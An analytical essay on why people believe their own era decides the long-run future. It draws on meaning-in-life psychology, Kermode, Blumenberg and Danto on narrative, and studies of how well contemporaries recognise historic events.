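# Why people want to believe they live at the climax of history: meaning, significance and narrative motives

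## The belief in a decisive present, and how a motive could produce it

Decisive-age belief is the belief that events within one's own lifetime will settle the long-run future. People have held it in many periods. Some expected a god to end the world, others expected a revolution or an invention to perfect it, and some people today expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do either. The belief may appeal to people whatever the evidence for it, because it gives an ordinary life a place in a very large story. If that appeal helps explain why people hold it, it is a motivated belief, meaning one that a person forms or keeps partly because holding it satisfies a need.

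A motivated belief can be true. A patient who wants a lump to be harmless may decide that it is before any test, and a biopsy may then show that it is. Historical cases can be less clear. In the third century BCE, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states at once, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) quotes the speech in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* as an example of how people overrate the importance of whatever is in front of them. But Qin did unify China in 221 BCE, and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912. Although Li Si was trying to win over a king, he may have been roughly right about the stakes, at least for China.

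### Catastrophe, fulfilment and the fork

The belief comes in three forms, which give the believer quite different parts to play.

In the catastrophe form, the world, or at least the part the believer cares about, ends in ruin. The believer is a witness or a victim.

In the fulfilment form, history reaches the condition it was always heading for. Many nineteenth-century Americans believed that God had chosen their country to advance a free society in the New World. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *The History of the World* traces this idea, known as manifest destiny, to much older biblical ideas about the direction of history. The telegraph, which inventors in Britain and America developed in the 1840s, raised similar hopes. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Victorian Internet*, people expected it to bring universal understanding and peace, and blamed it when neither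 came. Francis Fukuyama's thesis that history has a direction and that capitalist liberal democracy is its endpoint is a secular and more sober version.

In the fork form, the future could go very well or very badly, and people now alive will choose which. MacAskill describes a modern example, the Value Lock-In view, which holds that somebody will soon invent a technology that lets the agents alive at the time preserve their values indefinitely and so control the rest of civilisation's future. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writers most closely associated with this view, think the technology is AI more intelligent than humans. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that controlling such a system is "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether or not people succeed.

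These forms overlap. Many Christian millenarians expect a period of ruin and then a thousand years of peace. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined planetary civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves, after which some limit its use and survive while others perish. MacAskill calls the belief that humanity has reached this stage the Time of Perils view. It resembles the catastrophe form, but he makes it a fork by adding that the period matters for what people ought to do only if they can lower the risk. This condition is important psychologically because someone who might prevent the end gets much more from the belief than someone who can only wait for it.

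### Chronocentrism and the hinge of history

The sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" in the journal *Futures* in 1974, modelling it on "ethnocentrism". He used it for the belief that one's own times matter more than any others. Most people now quote a later definition from *The Victorian Internet*, the journalist Tom Standage's history of the telegraph: "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history". Other writers use the word more broadly. A blog post in The Jerusalem Post applies it to people who take their own era as the norm for all others, and to those who think today's troubles must be the worst ever. The economist Marc Bellemare, in *Chronocentrism*, finds it in Fukuyama, in millenarians, and in Jeremy Rifkin's prediction that jobs will steadily disappear.

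Chronocentrism here means the tendency to treat one's own period as the most important in history. This habit of mind differs from decisive-age belief, which is a claim about the world. A person could have the habit without the belief. Rifkin's forecast of a new phase in history, for example, does not imply that the phase will settle everything after it. Someone without the habit could still reach the belief by looking carefully at the evidence and finding it strong.

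The hinge of history is a period when people have unusually large influence over the long-run future. The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries.

Parfit's few centuries are longer than a lifetime, so decisive-age belief is the bolder claim. MacAskill also distinguishes pivotal times from influential ones. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the whole human future but could not have known it. The hunter-gatherer lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but had no real influence, since nobody can use an opportunity they cannot see. MacAskill therefore measures a time's influence by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly, and he concludes that the present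 is probably not among the most influential times. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that this definition is ambiguous in important ways and criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments.

There may be no good definition of the hinge of history. Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, examined six candidates and added one of their own. They asked whether each centred on human agency, bore on decisions and had implications for the use of resources, and none met all three criteria. They also argue that the dangers of the present justify strong action even if the present is not the most critical moment in history. Someone can therefore spend a career on such a danger without holding decisive-age belief, so the career alone is poor evidence of the belief.

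### What a decisive age could add to a life

Psychologists who study meaning in life ask how meaningful people's lives feel to them, not what the meaning of life is. King and Hicks (2021), in *The Science of Meaning in Life*, report a consensus that this feeling has three main parts. Coherence is the feeling that one's life and the world make sense, which questionnaires measure with statements such as "I can make sense of the things that happen in my life". Purpose is the feeling that valued goals guide what one does. Mattering is the feeling that one's existence makes a difference, which questionnaires measure with statements such as "Whether my life ever existed matters even in the grand scheme of the universe".

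A bookkeeper in 1983 might come to believe that the next few years will decide whether there is a nuclear war. The missile deployments on the evening news, the shelter sign at the library and her son's reluctance to plan for college now seem to her parts of one situation, which gives her a sense of coherence. She joins a disarmament group and spends her Tuesday evenings addressing envelopes, which gives her week a purpose it lacked before. She also thinks that everyone who might ever be born depends on whether people like her prevent the war, so even addressing envelopes seems significant to her. Her belief may be reasonable, and it also supplies all three parts of felt meaning at once.

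The bookkeeper holds the fork form. If she had thought the war was inevitable, the news would have made just as much sense to her, but she would have had little reason to address envelopes. The fulfilment form probably falls in between, since a believer can feel part of a great movement while thinking it will triumph without help. If a need for meaning draws people to the belief that they live in a decisive age, it should, other things being equal, draw them most strongly to the fork form.

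In an earlier study by George and Park, feelings of mattering, purpose and coherence together accounted for 60 to 71% of the variation in how meaningful people judged their lives to be. Everyone answered at a single time, however, so the study could not show which feeling came first. For *Meaning Is About Mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) therefore questioned people twice, one month apart, first with 168 students and then with 442 people recruited online. They registered their plan for the second group in advance. In both groups a sense of mattering predicted later judgements of meaning, while a sense of purpose or coherence did not. A month is short, the measures are self-reports, and predicting later judgements does not establish that mattering causes them. Still, the result points to mattering, the part of meaning that a decisive age would supply most abundantly.

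People have much easier ways to find significance, however. *The three meanings of meaning in life*, by Martela and Steger, defines significance as a sense that life has inherent value and is worth living, which a person could get from a garden. Family and friends can also supply a more demanding kind, the sense that one matters. *Interpersonal mattering and the experience of meaning in life* (2025) reports that mattering to other people contributes to felt meaning at least as much as mattering on a cosmic scale, and that people in an experiment found their lives more meaningful after researchers made them feel more important to others.

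Meaning is also common. King and Hicks cite a Gallup poll of 132 nations in which, on average, 91% of people said their lives had a special purpose or meaning. Very few of them can have got it from believing that they live at the climax of history. Anyone who explains this belief by a need for meaning therefore has to say why the ordinary sources of meaning fail some people, or why some people want more than these sources provide.

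### From attraction to belief

The discussion so far covers only whether the belief is attractive. A person can find the idea of a decisive age thrilling but reject it for lack of evidence, or hate the idea and still accept it.

A researcher could test whether the belief is attractive by comparing how meaningful life feels to believers and to otherwise similar nonbelievers. A better test would be to give people, at random, an account of the present as either decisive or ordinary, and then measure their sense of mattering. King and Hicks describe a non-experimental finding about another worldview. People with stronger right-wing authoritarian views report more meaning in life, mainly because they have a stronger sense of mattering. This does not show that anyone adopted those views in order to matter, and King and Hicks note that researchers often assume worldviews serve such needs but have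 rarely tested the assumption directly.

To show that the attraction causes the belief, researchers would have to show that people with a stronger need adopt the belief more often than others who have the same evidence. A correlation between the need and the belief is not enough, because the belief can also cause the need. A person who becomes convinced that the world is at stake may begin to want a life that counts as a result.

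The belief can also arise without a motive. MacAskill points out that people see the importance of current events far more easily than that of future events, which involve technologies and institutions that do not exist yet, or of past events, which they take for granted. This bias, which he calls salience, would make the present look special even to someone who took no comfort from the thought. A related pattern appears in how people see themselves. Bellemare (2013), in *Chronocentrism and the "End of History" Illusion*, cites a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, who at every age believed either that they had changed a lot in the past decade or that they would change little in the next. He takes the result as strong support for his view of chronocentrism. That goes too far, because the participants were judging their own personalities and tastes, and a person can expect to stay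 the same while the world changes completely. The study also does not show whether the illusion comforts people or is simply a prediction error.

If a need does play a part, it could lead to the belief by three routes.

The most familiar way a motive could produce this belief is by biasing reasoning. People who want a conclusion to be true accept weaker arguments for it, look harder for flaws in the arguments against it, and stop searching once they have a satisfying answer. MacAskill suspects something like this in himself and in Parfit. Both wanted the world to do much more about the risk of extinction, and convincing others that the risk was high would serve that aim even if it were low, so they might overstate the case without noticing. He adds that once people have a conclusion, they tend to gather arguments for it. His example involves a wish to protect people rather than a need to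 matter, but both could bias judgement in the same direction. Researchers could test for this bias by increasing the need to matter in a randomly chosen half of a group, showing everyone the same evidence, and comparing their conclusions.

The second route is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who joins or stays in a group rather than from anyone changing their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a town's 10,000 people have a strong need to matter, and that one person in ten holds decisive-age belief, with or without the need. That makes 100 believers with the strong need and 900 without it. A movement then forms around the belief, and half of the believers with the need join, but only one in twenty of those without it. The movement has 50 members with the need and 45 without, so more than half of its members have a need that only a tenth of the town shares, although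 the need had no effect on who believed. A visitor who surveyed the movement would easily conclude, wrongly, that its members believe because they want to matter.

Selection can also produce belief indirectly, when people join for the company or the sense of importance, hear the movement's arguments every week and come to accept them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to question people before they join and find believers who never joined anything. The difference affects how a motive bears on credibility, since in the invented town it is no evidence against the members' reasons.

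The third route is the retelling of stories. People repeat what grips them, and a forecast in which everything depends on the next ten years is easier to retell than one in which things go on much as before. Suppose two such forecasts are equally well supported and start with equal audiences, but each person who hears the dramatic one passes it on to 1.2 others on average, while each person who hears the dull one passes it on to one. After ten rounds of retelling, the newest hearers of the dramatic forecast outnumber those of the dull one by about six to one. Someone who comes in at that point may have no unusual need to matter and may weigh everything they hear fairly, but dramatic forecasts are already overrepresented in what they hear. A questionnaire about that person's motives would not reveal the cause, so the evidence would have to come from the retelling. Researchers could write matched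 pairs of forecasts, equally well supported, and count which ones people choose to pass on.

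## How an ending gives meaning to the middle

Like a novel, a forecast in which the next ten years decide everything has an ending that earlier events seem to lead up to. People may like such forecasts because they want history to have the shape of a story, with their own lives at a recognisable point in it. The literary critic Frank Kermode argued in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967) that people cannot make sense of their lives without imagining endings of this kind.

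### People in the middle

His argument starts from people's place in time. They are born "in the middest" (an old spelling of "midst"), with history long under way, and die while it is still going on, so nobody sees how the world began or how it will turn out.

Kermode then assumes that events have meaning as parts of a whole. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, the hero flees the ruins of Troy and wanders for years before he reaches Italy, where his descendants will found Rome. His wanderings matter because they lead to the founding of Rome. A Christian who reads the Bible as a history of the world can think of every event this way, since the book opens with the creation and closes with a vision of the end. Historians are in a similar position, because the significance of an event often depends on later ones, as the philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out.

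A whole of this kind needs an end. People in the middle cannot see the end, so they imagine one that fits the beginning and the middle. Kermode calls this fit a concord.

People also tend to imagine the end as close to their own time. Kermode observes that most interpreters of Revelation, the last book of the Bible, have thought the end was near. In a later lecture he argues more generally that anyone who thinks about the future assumes their own time stands in an extraordinary relation to it. If he is right, chronocentrism is more a by-product of any thinking about the future than the form of egotism Standage described.

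Kermode's best-known illustration is a clock. People say it goes "tick-tock", although they supply the difference between the two sounds themselves. "Tick" serves as a small beginning and "tock" as a small end, which gives the interval between them a shape that the interval between "tock" and the next "tick" lacks. Kermode cites experiments in which people listened to repeated rhythms. They could accurately reproduce the interval inside each group of sounds, but they had no spontaneous grasp of the interval between groups, even when it stayed the same. He takes tick-tock as a model of a plot, which gives shape to time that would otherwise merely pass.

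Kermode draws the contrast with two Greek words, *chronos* for passing time and *kairos* for a moment that gets its significance from its relation to the end. The biblical scholar James Barr had already objected that the New Testament writers do not use the words so neatly. Kermode accepts much of the criticism but keeps the distinction, because he thinks the wish to draw it is revealing.

Kermode concludes more from the experiments than they support. They concern short rhythms that a listener can take in as a unit. A long novel is already too long for that, as Kermode says, and history is much longer. The idea that people grasp history as they grasp a rhythm is only a suggestive analogy.

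### Fictions, myths and failed dates

Kermode thinks people can imagine an end without being deluded. He distinguishes fictions, which people know to be untrue but find useful, from myths, which are fictions that people have come to take as true. In one of his examples, a husband and wife die at the same moment, and a court may treat the wife as having died first so that nobody has to pay estate duty twice. Someone who concluded that wives really do die before their husbands would have turned this fiction into a myth. Kermode's gravest example of a myth is antisemitism. He contrasts it with *King Lear*, from which an audience can learn something about death without believing that any of it happened.

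He sets both apart from hypotheses, which people test and give up if they fail. The belief that one's own age is decisive can be a hypothesis. Someone who predicted in 1983 that a nuclear war would break out by 1990 made a claim that events could refute. Another person might have made the same prediction but treated it as a myth, and the difference would have shown only when 1990 came without a war.

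Kermode collects many cases in which the predicted date of the end passed. When the world survived the year 1000, some Christians decided they should have counted the thousand years from Christ's death instead of his birth, which moved the end to 1033. The Italian abbot Joachim of Fiore, who died in 1202, divided history into three ages. He multiplied the forty-two generations between Abraham and Christ by thirty years each and concluded that the last transition would begin in 1260. People who accepted the scheme later cast the emperor Frederick II as either the Antichrist or the good emperor of the last days, depending on their party. Frederick's death in 1250 contradicted both versions, but the speculation continued.

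A later Italian prophet, Davide Lazzaretti, named 1878 as the year of crisis. The king of Italy and the pope both died that year, and Lazzaretti was killed when he moved to succeed them. Some of his followers were still waiting seventy years later. By then they were also communists, and they took an attempt on the life of the party's leader, Palmiro Togliatti, as the sign that the day had come.

Kermode compares these revisions to a reader's response to a plot twist. The story does not go as expected, but the reader still wants the ending and enjoys reaching it by a less obvious route. Likewise, he writes, "Apocalypse can be disconfirmed without being discredited". He infers that people have a permanent need to live by the pattern rather than the facts.

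The cases are weaker evidence for such a need than they seem. Historians know about the groups that recalculated the date because they left books, prophets and followers, while people who lost interest mostly left nothing. Kermode himself mentions the view that disappointment over Christ's delayed return caused the desertions from the Church in the second century. He also describes a long tradition of learned sceptics, including the monk Adso, who argued in 954 that nobody could predict the end, although he was sure that a Frankish emperor would first have to lay his sceptre on the Mount of Olives. A need that everyone shares cannot by itself explain why some people recalculated, some gave up and others never believed in the date.

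### From a coming end to a permanent crisis

The failures also changed what educated believers meant by the end. The first Christians expected Christ to return soon, but in Kermode's account, Paul and John had already begun to think of the end as something that happens at every moment. Believers increasingly took the time that remained to mean the time until their own death. Kermode describes this as a move from an imminent end to an immanent one, present throughout history. John also plays on the Greek word *krisis*, which means both "judgement" and "separation", and Kermode traces the modern idea of crisis to this.

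Kermode traces the idea that the crisis never ends to Joachim's period of transition, a short passage from one age to another. Joachim based this period on the three and a half years for which, according to Revelation, a beast will reign before the last days. Kermode argues that modern people have turned the passage into an age of its own. They think that technology and art are always in transition, so they find themselves in a perpetual crisis of morals and politics.

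The idea of an immanent end explains chronocentrism better than it explains decisive-age belief. A person who feels that every year is critical will feel that this one is too. But decisive-age belief requires the present to differ from the centuries before and after it, and a perpetual crisis gives no reason to think so. An immanent end can even make a forecast unnecessary, since a theologian who holds that any moment may be the moment of judgement can find an ordinary afternoon urgent without naming a date.

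### Would a distant ending do?

Kermode's argument explains why people might want history to have an end, but not why they should want it soon. Extending his clock example to the novel, he says the writer must keep the reader expecting the final "tock", "however remote tock may be". A distant end could give meaning to a life in the same way. A mason working on a cathedral knows what his stones are for because he has the finished building in mind, even if it will be completed a hundred years after his death.

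A near ending may still be easier to use than a distant one. Kermode notes that a long novel needs more devices than a short rhythm to hold its parts together. Similarly, an end ten years off probably takes less effort to keep in mind than one ten thousand years off. That would give near endings an advantage with storytellers and their audiences, but it would not show that anyone needs them.

Immanuel Kant's explanation of why people expect the world to end also doesn't specify when it will end. In *Das Ende aller Dinge* ("The End of All Things", 1794), he asked why people expect an end at all. According to *The idea of the end* (2021), he opened a distinctly modern field of inquiry with this question. He answered that people see value in the world's continuing only if the rational beings in it fulfil the final purpose of their existence. If there were no such purpose, or nobody ever achieved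 it, creation would seem to them like a play without an ending, from which they could learn nothing about what the author intended.

The English word "end" can mean either a stopping point or a purpose. A play that stops because the theatre has caught fire ends without giving the audience narrative closure, the sense that a story's ending has answered its questions and given its events their place. The people Kant describes want closure for the world, which a mere halt would not give them.

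Kant's end of all things also has no date. It is the end of people as beings in time, but in the moral order it is also the beginning of their continued existence outside time. *The idea of the end* interprets it as a cosmological idea, Kant's term for a thought about the world as a whole, which no possible experience could match. A person could accept Kant's account without having an opinion about whether the present century is special.

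In *Kermode's purpose*, a review in *The Spectator*, Cox (1967) saw a similar gap and asked whether Kermode had made "too huge a jump" from the desire for apocalypse to the need to think in beginnings, middles and ends. The objection is a good one, and it applies just as well in the other direction, since a reader who wants to know how a novel ends does not usually want the last page to come next. Cox also wondered whether modern people are really unable to relax into the present, as the American poet Gary Snyder perhaps does in some of his poems. Most people already find their lives meaningful, which gives this second doubt some support.

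Cox also retells a case from Kermode's last lecture, that of Christopher Burney, a British agent whom the Germans captured in occupied France and kept in solitary confinement. To preserve his sanity, Burney decided that he would be free by Christmas. When Christmas passed, he worked out a new date from the time the Allies would need to collect enough tanks and landing craft. He revised his prediction much as the people who moved the end of the world to 1033 had done, and he too wanted the end to be near, but it was only the end of his imprisonment. He wanted it soon because he was suffering and hoped to be alive for the liberation, which has little to do with the form of stories.

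### One lifetime and the time of the world

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1986), in *Lebenszeit und Weltzeit* ("Lifetime and World Time"), offers a reason why a near end in particular appeals to people. He thought a single life is too short to experience what people call the world. Goebel (2001), in *Die Apokalypse der Vernunft*, a critical study of Blumenberg's writings on the end of the world, explains how Blumenberg got from this mismatch to the appeal of a near end.

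People busy with their daily affairs hardly notice the mismatch between their own lifetime and the time of the world. Once they reflect on it, they see that the world existed long before them and will soon be as if they had never lived. Blumenberg calls this thought the most outrageous demand that the world makes on life. It leads people to wish that the two times coincided. He thinks this wish explains how a single preacher could set whole peoples in motion with very little eloquence. The preacher only had to convince them that those now alive would still experience everything there was to experience.

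This promise largely supplies the step missing from Kermode's argument. The mason knows how the cathedral will look but will never stand in it. Someone who wants to be present at the ending needs it to come within their own life. Kermode comes close to this when he says that people imagine themselves past the end, perhaps among a few survivors, to see the whole structure. He also calls the end of the world a figure for a person's own death, but the two need not happen at the same time, and Blumenberg gives a reason why people would want them to.

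What he describes as one wish is really several, and they do not all favour the same belief.

People may want the end to come in their lifetime because they wish to miss nothing, or because they don't want the world to outlive them. Blumenberg suspected that the early Christians' expectation of a near end appealed to people partly because, if they had to be frail and finite, they wanted everything else to be so too. In *Ende*, an article on Blumenberg's idea of the end, Weidner (2014) quotes a similar complaint, that the world will carry on untouched and enjoy pleasures that the individual never had. People may also want relief. In unpublished notes that Weidner quotes, Blumenberg wrote that there is always a demand for the end of the world among people who cannot cope with their lives or think that they cannot. Klünder and Saß develop this side of his thought in *Apokalyptik* and treat apocalyptic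 thinking as a coping strategy.

The catastrophe form of decisive-age belief satisfies all of these wishes, at least for someone who lives to see the end. The fork form, in which people now alive choose between ruin and paradise, satisfies them only in part. If they choose well, the world will outlive them by a very long time, and their successors may be far happier than they were. Someone who resents being outlived would find this worse than an ordinary future. The fork form does let believers live at the moment that counts, after which there may be little of importance left to miss. It also answers the complaint that the world would be the same without them, provided they can affect the outcome. Blumenberg therefore explains the attraction of catastrophe more directly than the attraction of the fork.

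Blumenberg's extreme example is Adolf Hitler, whom he quotes as saying that fate had commanded him to complete everything within one short human life. In the last days of the war, Hitler allegedly added that he and his followers might go down, but would take a world with them. As the philosopher Willem Styfhals explains Blumenberg's reading of the second remark, Hitler could not bear the world's indifference to his downfall, so he invented a story in which his own death was also the end of the world. The example shows what a person with an army might do to make his lifetime and the world's coincide. It is poor evidence that the wish is common, and ordinary ambition and a refusal to surrender could account for both remarks.

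The early Christians would be better evidence, because there were many of them, but their history is disputed. Blumenberg, like Kermode, thought that Christ's delayed return had forced them to rethink their faith. Weidner reports that the theologian Ulrich Wilckens doubted this account, arguing that the surviving sources hardly support it and that Blumenberg exaggerates how far the first Christians had turned away from the world.

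Blumenberg also thought that modern science had made the mismatch more painful. Cosmologists kept extending the time of the world while a human life remained short, and he compared the growing gap to a pair of scissors opening. The principle that entropy increases also implies that the universe will eventually run down until nothing can live in it. According to Goebel, Blumenberg considered this the hardest thing people have had to accept, because in the end nobody will be left to remember anything. This end should have comforted people if all they wanted was for the world to have one, but it answers none of their questions and comes much too late for anyone now alive to see.

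If the widening gap between a human lifetime and the age of the world drives people to expect a near end, the expectation should have spread as estimates of the world's age grew. The record does not obviously show this. Kermode lists ten years for which people predicted the end, from 195 to 1666, all before modern geology and cosmology, when most Christians thought the world was only some thousands of years old. He doubted that the figure mattered much, because people want to know what a single life amounts to beside the world's age, whether that is six thousand or five thousand million years. Weidner gives a more defensible version of Blumenberg's view, in which modern people are susceptible to fantasies of the end because they have lost the religious doctrines that once dealt with the gap. To test that, a historian would need to know how many people in each period expected a near end, which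 a list of dates cannot show.

People can also close the gap by lengthening their own time instead of shortening the world's. They can believe in an afterlife, or seek what psychologists call symbolic immortality through works, descendants or a cause. Blumenberg himself valued memory highly and thought that individuals have a claim not to be forgotten after they die. Someone who expects to go to heaven, or to live on in the stories their grandchildren tell, has an answer to Blumenberg's complaint without needing any view about the next ten years.

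Neither Blumenberg nor Kermode compared believers with other people, so their accounts remain interpretations of texts and historical episodes. But the accounts lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by showing people three equally plausible forecasts in which history reaches a turning point after ten, forty or three hundred years. If people only want the story to have an ending, the three should appeal to them about equally, though the nearer dates may appeal slightly more because they are easier to imagine. If people want to be alive for the ending, the date they prefer should depend on their age. A turning point in forty years should appeal much more to a 25-year-old, who can expect to see it, than to a 70-year-old.

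## Whether people inside a story can tell where they are in it

Anyone who thinks history is reaching its climax has to judge how events will look from the end while they are still happening. Arthur Danto argued in the 1960s that nobody can know this, however much they know about the present.

### Danto's Ideal Chronicler

Danto started from what he called narrative sentences, which historians use all the time and which describe an event by what came later. One example is "the Thirty Years War began in 1618". In May of that year, Protestant nobles threw three of the emperor's officials from a window of Prague Castle, and the quarrel grew into a war that lasted until 1648. Nobody could have known this in 1618. Another of his examples is Isaac Newton's birth, which nobody could have described at the time as the birth of a famous scientist.

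Even better information about the present would not tell people where they are in a story. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it down immediately. The Chronicler's record of the Defenestration of Prague in 1618 would include what each noble in the room intended and how far the three men fell, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun. People are, in Danto's phrase, "temporally provincial with regard to the future". Haddock (2008), in *Danto's Dialectic*, reads this as good news for historians, because the later standpoint that separates them from the past also makes their knowledge of it possible.

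Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, separates two obstacles to knowing where one is in a story. Sometimes the later events have not happened, so there is nothing yet to know. When an animal population splits in two, a biologist who knew everything about every animal still could not tell whether a new species had begun, because that depends on many later generations. In other cases the facts are already there but people lack the concept they need. Charles Darwin spent hours in a Welsh valley in 1831 looking for fossils and overlooked the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left, although he later thought them as plain as the remains of a burnt house. People who wonder whether they live at a climax face both obstacles, since later generations may care most about something that nobody has a word for yet.

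Someone who calls the present the climax of history is also making a claim about the future, because they imply that nothing later will matter more. Someone in 1930 could know that the great powers of Europe were at peace, but not that they were between two world wars. Danto added that historians partly choose which story to place an event in, and he saw "an element of sheer arbitrariness" in the choice. This arbitrariness is largely not a problem for the belief that we live in a decisive age, though that belief is still a claim about a very long future. Whether the events of one lifetime settle the long-run future depends on causes and effects, whatever story a historian prefers.

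Danto's argument rules out knowledge of the future but not prediction. A pessimist in 1618 who understood the religious alliances could have predicted a long war and been right. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that the thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. On this view, the Chronicler missed nothing about the day in Prague, which became the start of a thirty-year war much as a woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter has a child in another city. Northcott also thinks Danto's cases have negligible practical importance, because everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. He quotes the philosopher Louis Mink, who pointed out that people may predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many people will go, when or where. Mink thought that every event may be predictable under some descriptions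 and unpredictable under others.

### Feeling that one understands

People in the middle of events often feel they understand where those events are heading. *Narrative Explanation* (Velleman, 2003) describes how a story can give people this feeling even when they have no idea what caused the events.

Velleman argues that events can make a good story without causing one another if they complete an emotional cadence, a sequence in which feelings arise and then find a resolution. He uses a story from Aristotle in which a man murders Mitys and later dies when a statue of Mitys falls on him. The murder did not make the statue fall, but it makes the audience indignant, and the murderer's death satisfies them. Velleman is answering the common view that stories explain events by showing their causes, as in the novelist E. M. Forster's example, "The king died and then the queen died of grief", where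 grief connects the two deaths.

Fear and hope work well at the start of such a sequence because they are unstable. A frightened person runs away and calms down, and a hope either comes true or does not. Grief and gratification can end one because they do not drive people to change what caused them. The last emotion also absorbs the earlier ones, as when triumph at a happy ending includes relief from worry, so the audience finishes with a settled attitude to the whole story.

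Velleman considers this a kind of understanding, but of how to feel about the events. An audience goes wrong when "it mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure" and thinks it knows how the events came about. People reasonably find an account more believable when it explains more, so this mistake can also lead them to believe the account. Oedipus fulfils the prophecy about him through absurdly unlikely coincidences. Velleman thinks audiences accept them because they know the feeling of running away from a disaster and straight into it. He suspects that lawyers who tell juries a story benefit from the same confusion.

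He supports this with examples and by inviting readers to examine their own reactions, not with experiments. He is also discussing stories whose endings the audience has heard. A person living through a crisis is still afraid or hopeful, and so has no sense of closure to mistake for insight. A prophecy could provide that closure early. Someone who becomes certain that the world will end may feel something more like grief than fear, and may mistake the calm that follows for insight. The same could happen to someone certain of a happy ending, but a person who holds the fork form does not know which ending is coming.

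Another idea Velleman discusses suits the fork better. He takes it from Mink and W. B. Gallie, who compared following a story to watching a cricket match, where spectators know that one side will win or the teams will draw, but not which. The spectators make sense of each event by how it bears on the result. In *Treasure Island*, every major episode bears on the search for Flint's treasure, and a reader who sees this can grasp the book as a whole without knowing why the search succeeds. The bookkeeper of 1983 could get her sense of coherence the same way, by sorting news events according to whether they made war more or less likely, and she could do this just as easily if the danger were small.

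The historian Hayden White thought that people want closure for a moral reason. *The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality* (White, 1980) compares three ways of recording the past. Annals list events by year, chronicles come close to telling a story, and narrative histories have a plot and a conclusion. For the year 732, the annals of the monastery of Saint Gall note only that Charles fought the Saracens at Poitiers on a Saturday. Later historians made that battle a turning point in European history. White argued that historians want events to have a moral meaning, and that they impose closure on events that have no moral or ending of their own.

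White went too far in concluding that narrative history is unavoidably fictional. The philosopher Noël Carroll replied that a historian can select events and take a point of view without saying anything untrue. Velleman agrees, and thinks readers can avoid the confusion he describes if they watch for it. White's point about moral meaning is still useful for people judging their own time. Someone who thinks humanity has behaved recklessly for a century may find it fitting that the reckoning should come now, but as with the falling statue, that is no reason to expect it.

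### What officials marked as important

How well people recognise important events at the time can be partly tested. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) examined 1,952,029 cables, the messages that the US State Department and its embassies sent one another, from between 1973 and 1979. They compared how important each cable had seemed to the officials who wrote it with whether historians selected it decades later for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of the country's foreign policy. The historians selected 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand.

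Nobody had asked the officials which cables were historic, so the researchers built a score from 22 labels on the cables and weighted the labels based on a close reading by two historians. A cable scored higher if its author had classified it as secret or marked it for the president or secretary of state, and lower if the author had labelled it routine.

The score separated the selected cables from the others well when the researchers mixed the two in equal numbers. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty. In the full collection, though, the historians were only four percentage points more likely to have selected the highest-scoring cables than the lowest.

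The figures for 1979 show how both results can be true. The historians selected 168 of that year's roughly 322,000 cables. At the researchers' best cut-off, 770 cables scored high enough, and the historians had selected 17 of them. A cable above the cut-off was therefore about forty times as likely as a random one to appear in the official record, but its chance was still only about 2%.

The researchers also tried to approximate the Ideal Chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on the labels and text of the cables from 1973 to 1978, together with the historians' choices, and tested it on the cables from 1979. Nobody in 1979 had this advantage, because the historians had not yet made those choices. The model picked out 200 cables, including 27 of the 168 that the historians had selected. Another 83 concerned the same subjects as those 27, so the historians may not have needed them.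 Of the 168, one of the two that the model scored lowest was an unclassified administrative message about a policy against hiring gay people, which scholars now see as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". The cables are weak evidence for that. Officials usually mark a message secret or urgent because someone has to protect it or answer it, regardless of whether they think historians will want it. The researchers also chose the cut-off that best balanced false alarms and misses, so the 753 false alarms don't show that diplomats overrated 753 cables. And the historians, who could not have read every cable, may have kept only a few on each subject.

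Earning a place in an official record also matters far less than settling the long-run future, but the arithmetic still applies to larger claims. If very few of the events that seem decisive turn out to be decisive, even people whose judgement is much better than chance will usually be wrong when they pick one out.

### The atomic bomb in 1945

People do sometimes recognise a turning point at once. Risi and colleagues mention the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, and note that within days people saw the storming of the Bastille as a legitimate act of popular revolution. But the full significance of the storming became clear only months or years later, as their colleague Duncan Watts explains in the Cosmos article *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict*. The atomic bomb is a better example because some of the people who saw its importance wrote down their reasons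 before anyone had used it.

In June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, a committee of scientists in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck sent the US government a report on the bomb's political consequences. The committee argued that scientists in other countries, including the Soviet Union, already understood the basic physics, so secrecy could not protect an American monopoly for more than a few years. It also argued that governments that feared one another would want their own bombs, because a single bomb could devastate a city and there was no effective defence. The committee concluded that an arms race would follow unless governments agreed on international control. Governments reached no such agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

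General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. He and the committee's scientists disagreed about things that further evidence could settle, such as how much ore the Soviet Union had, and neither side needed a view about the overall course of history. The scientists could not have written "the nuclear arms race began in 1945", as a historian can now, but they could give good reasons to expect one.

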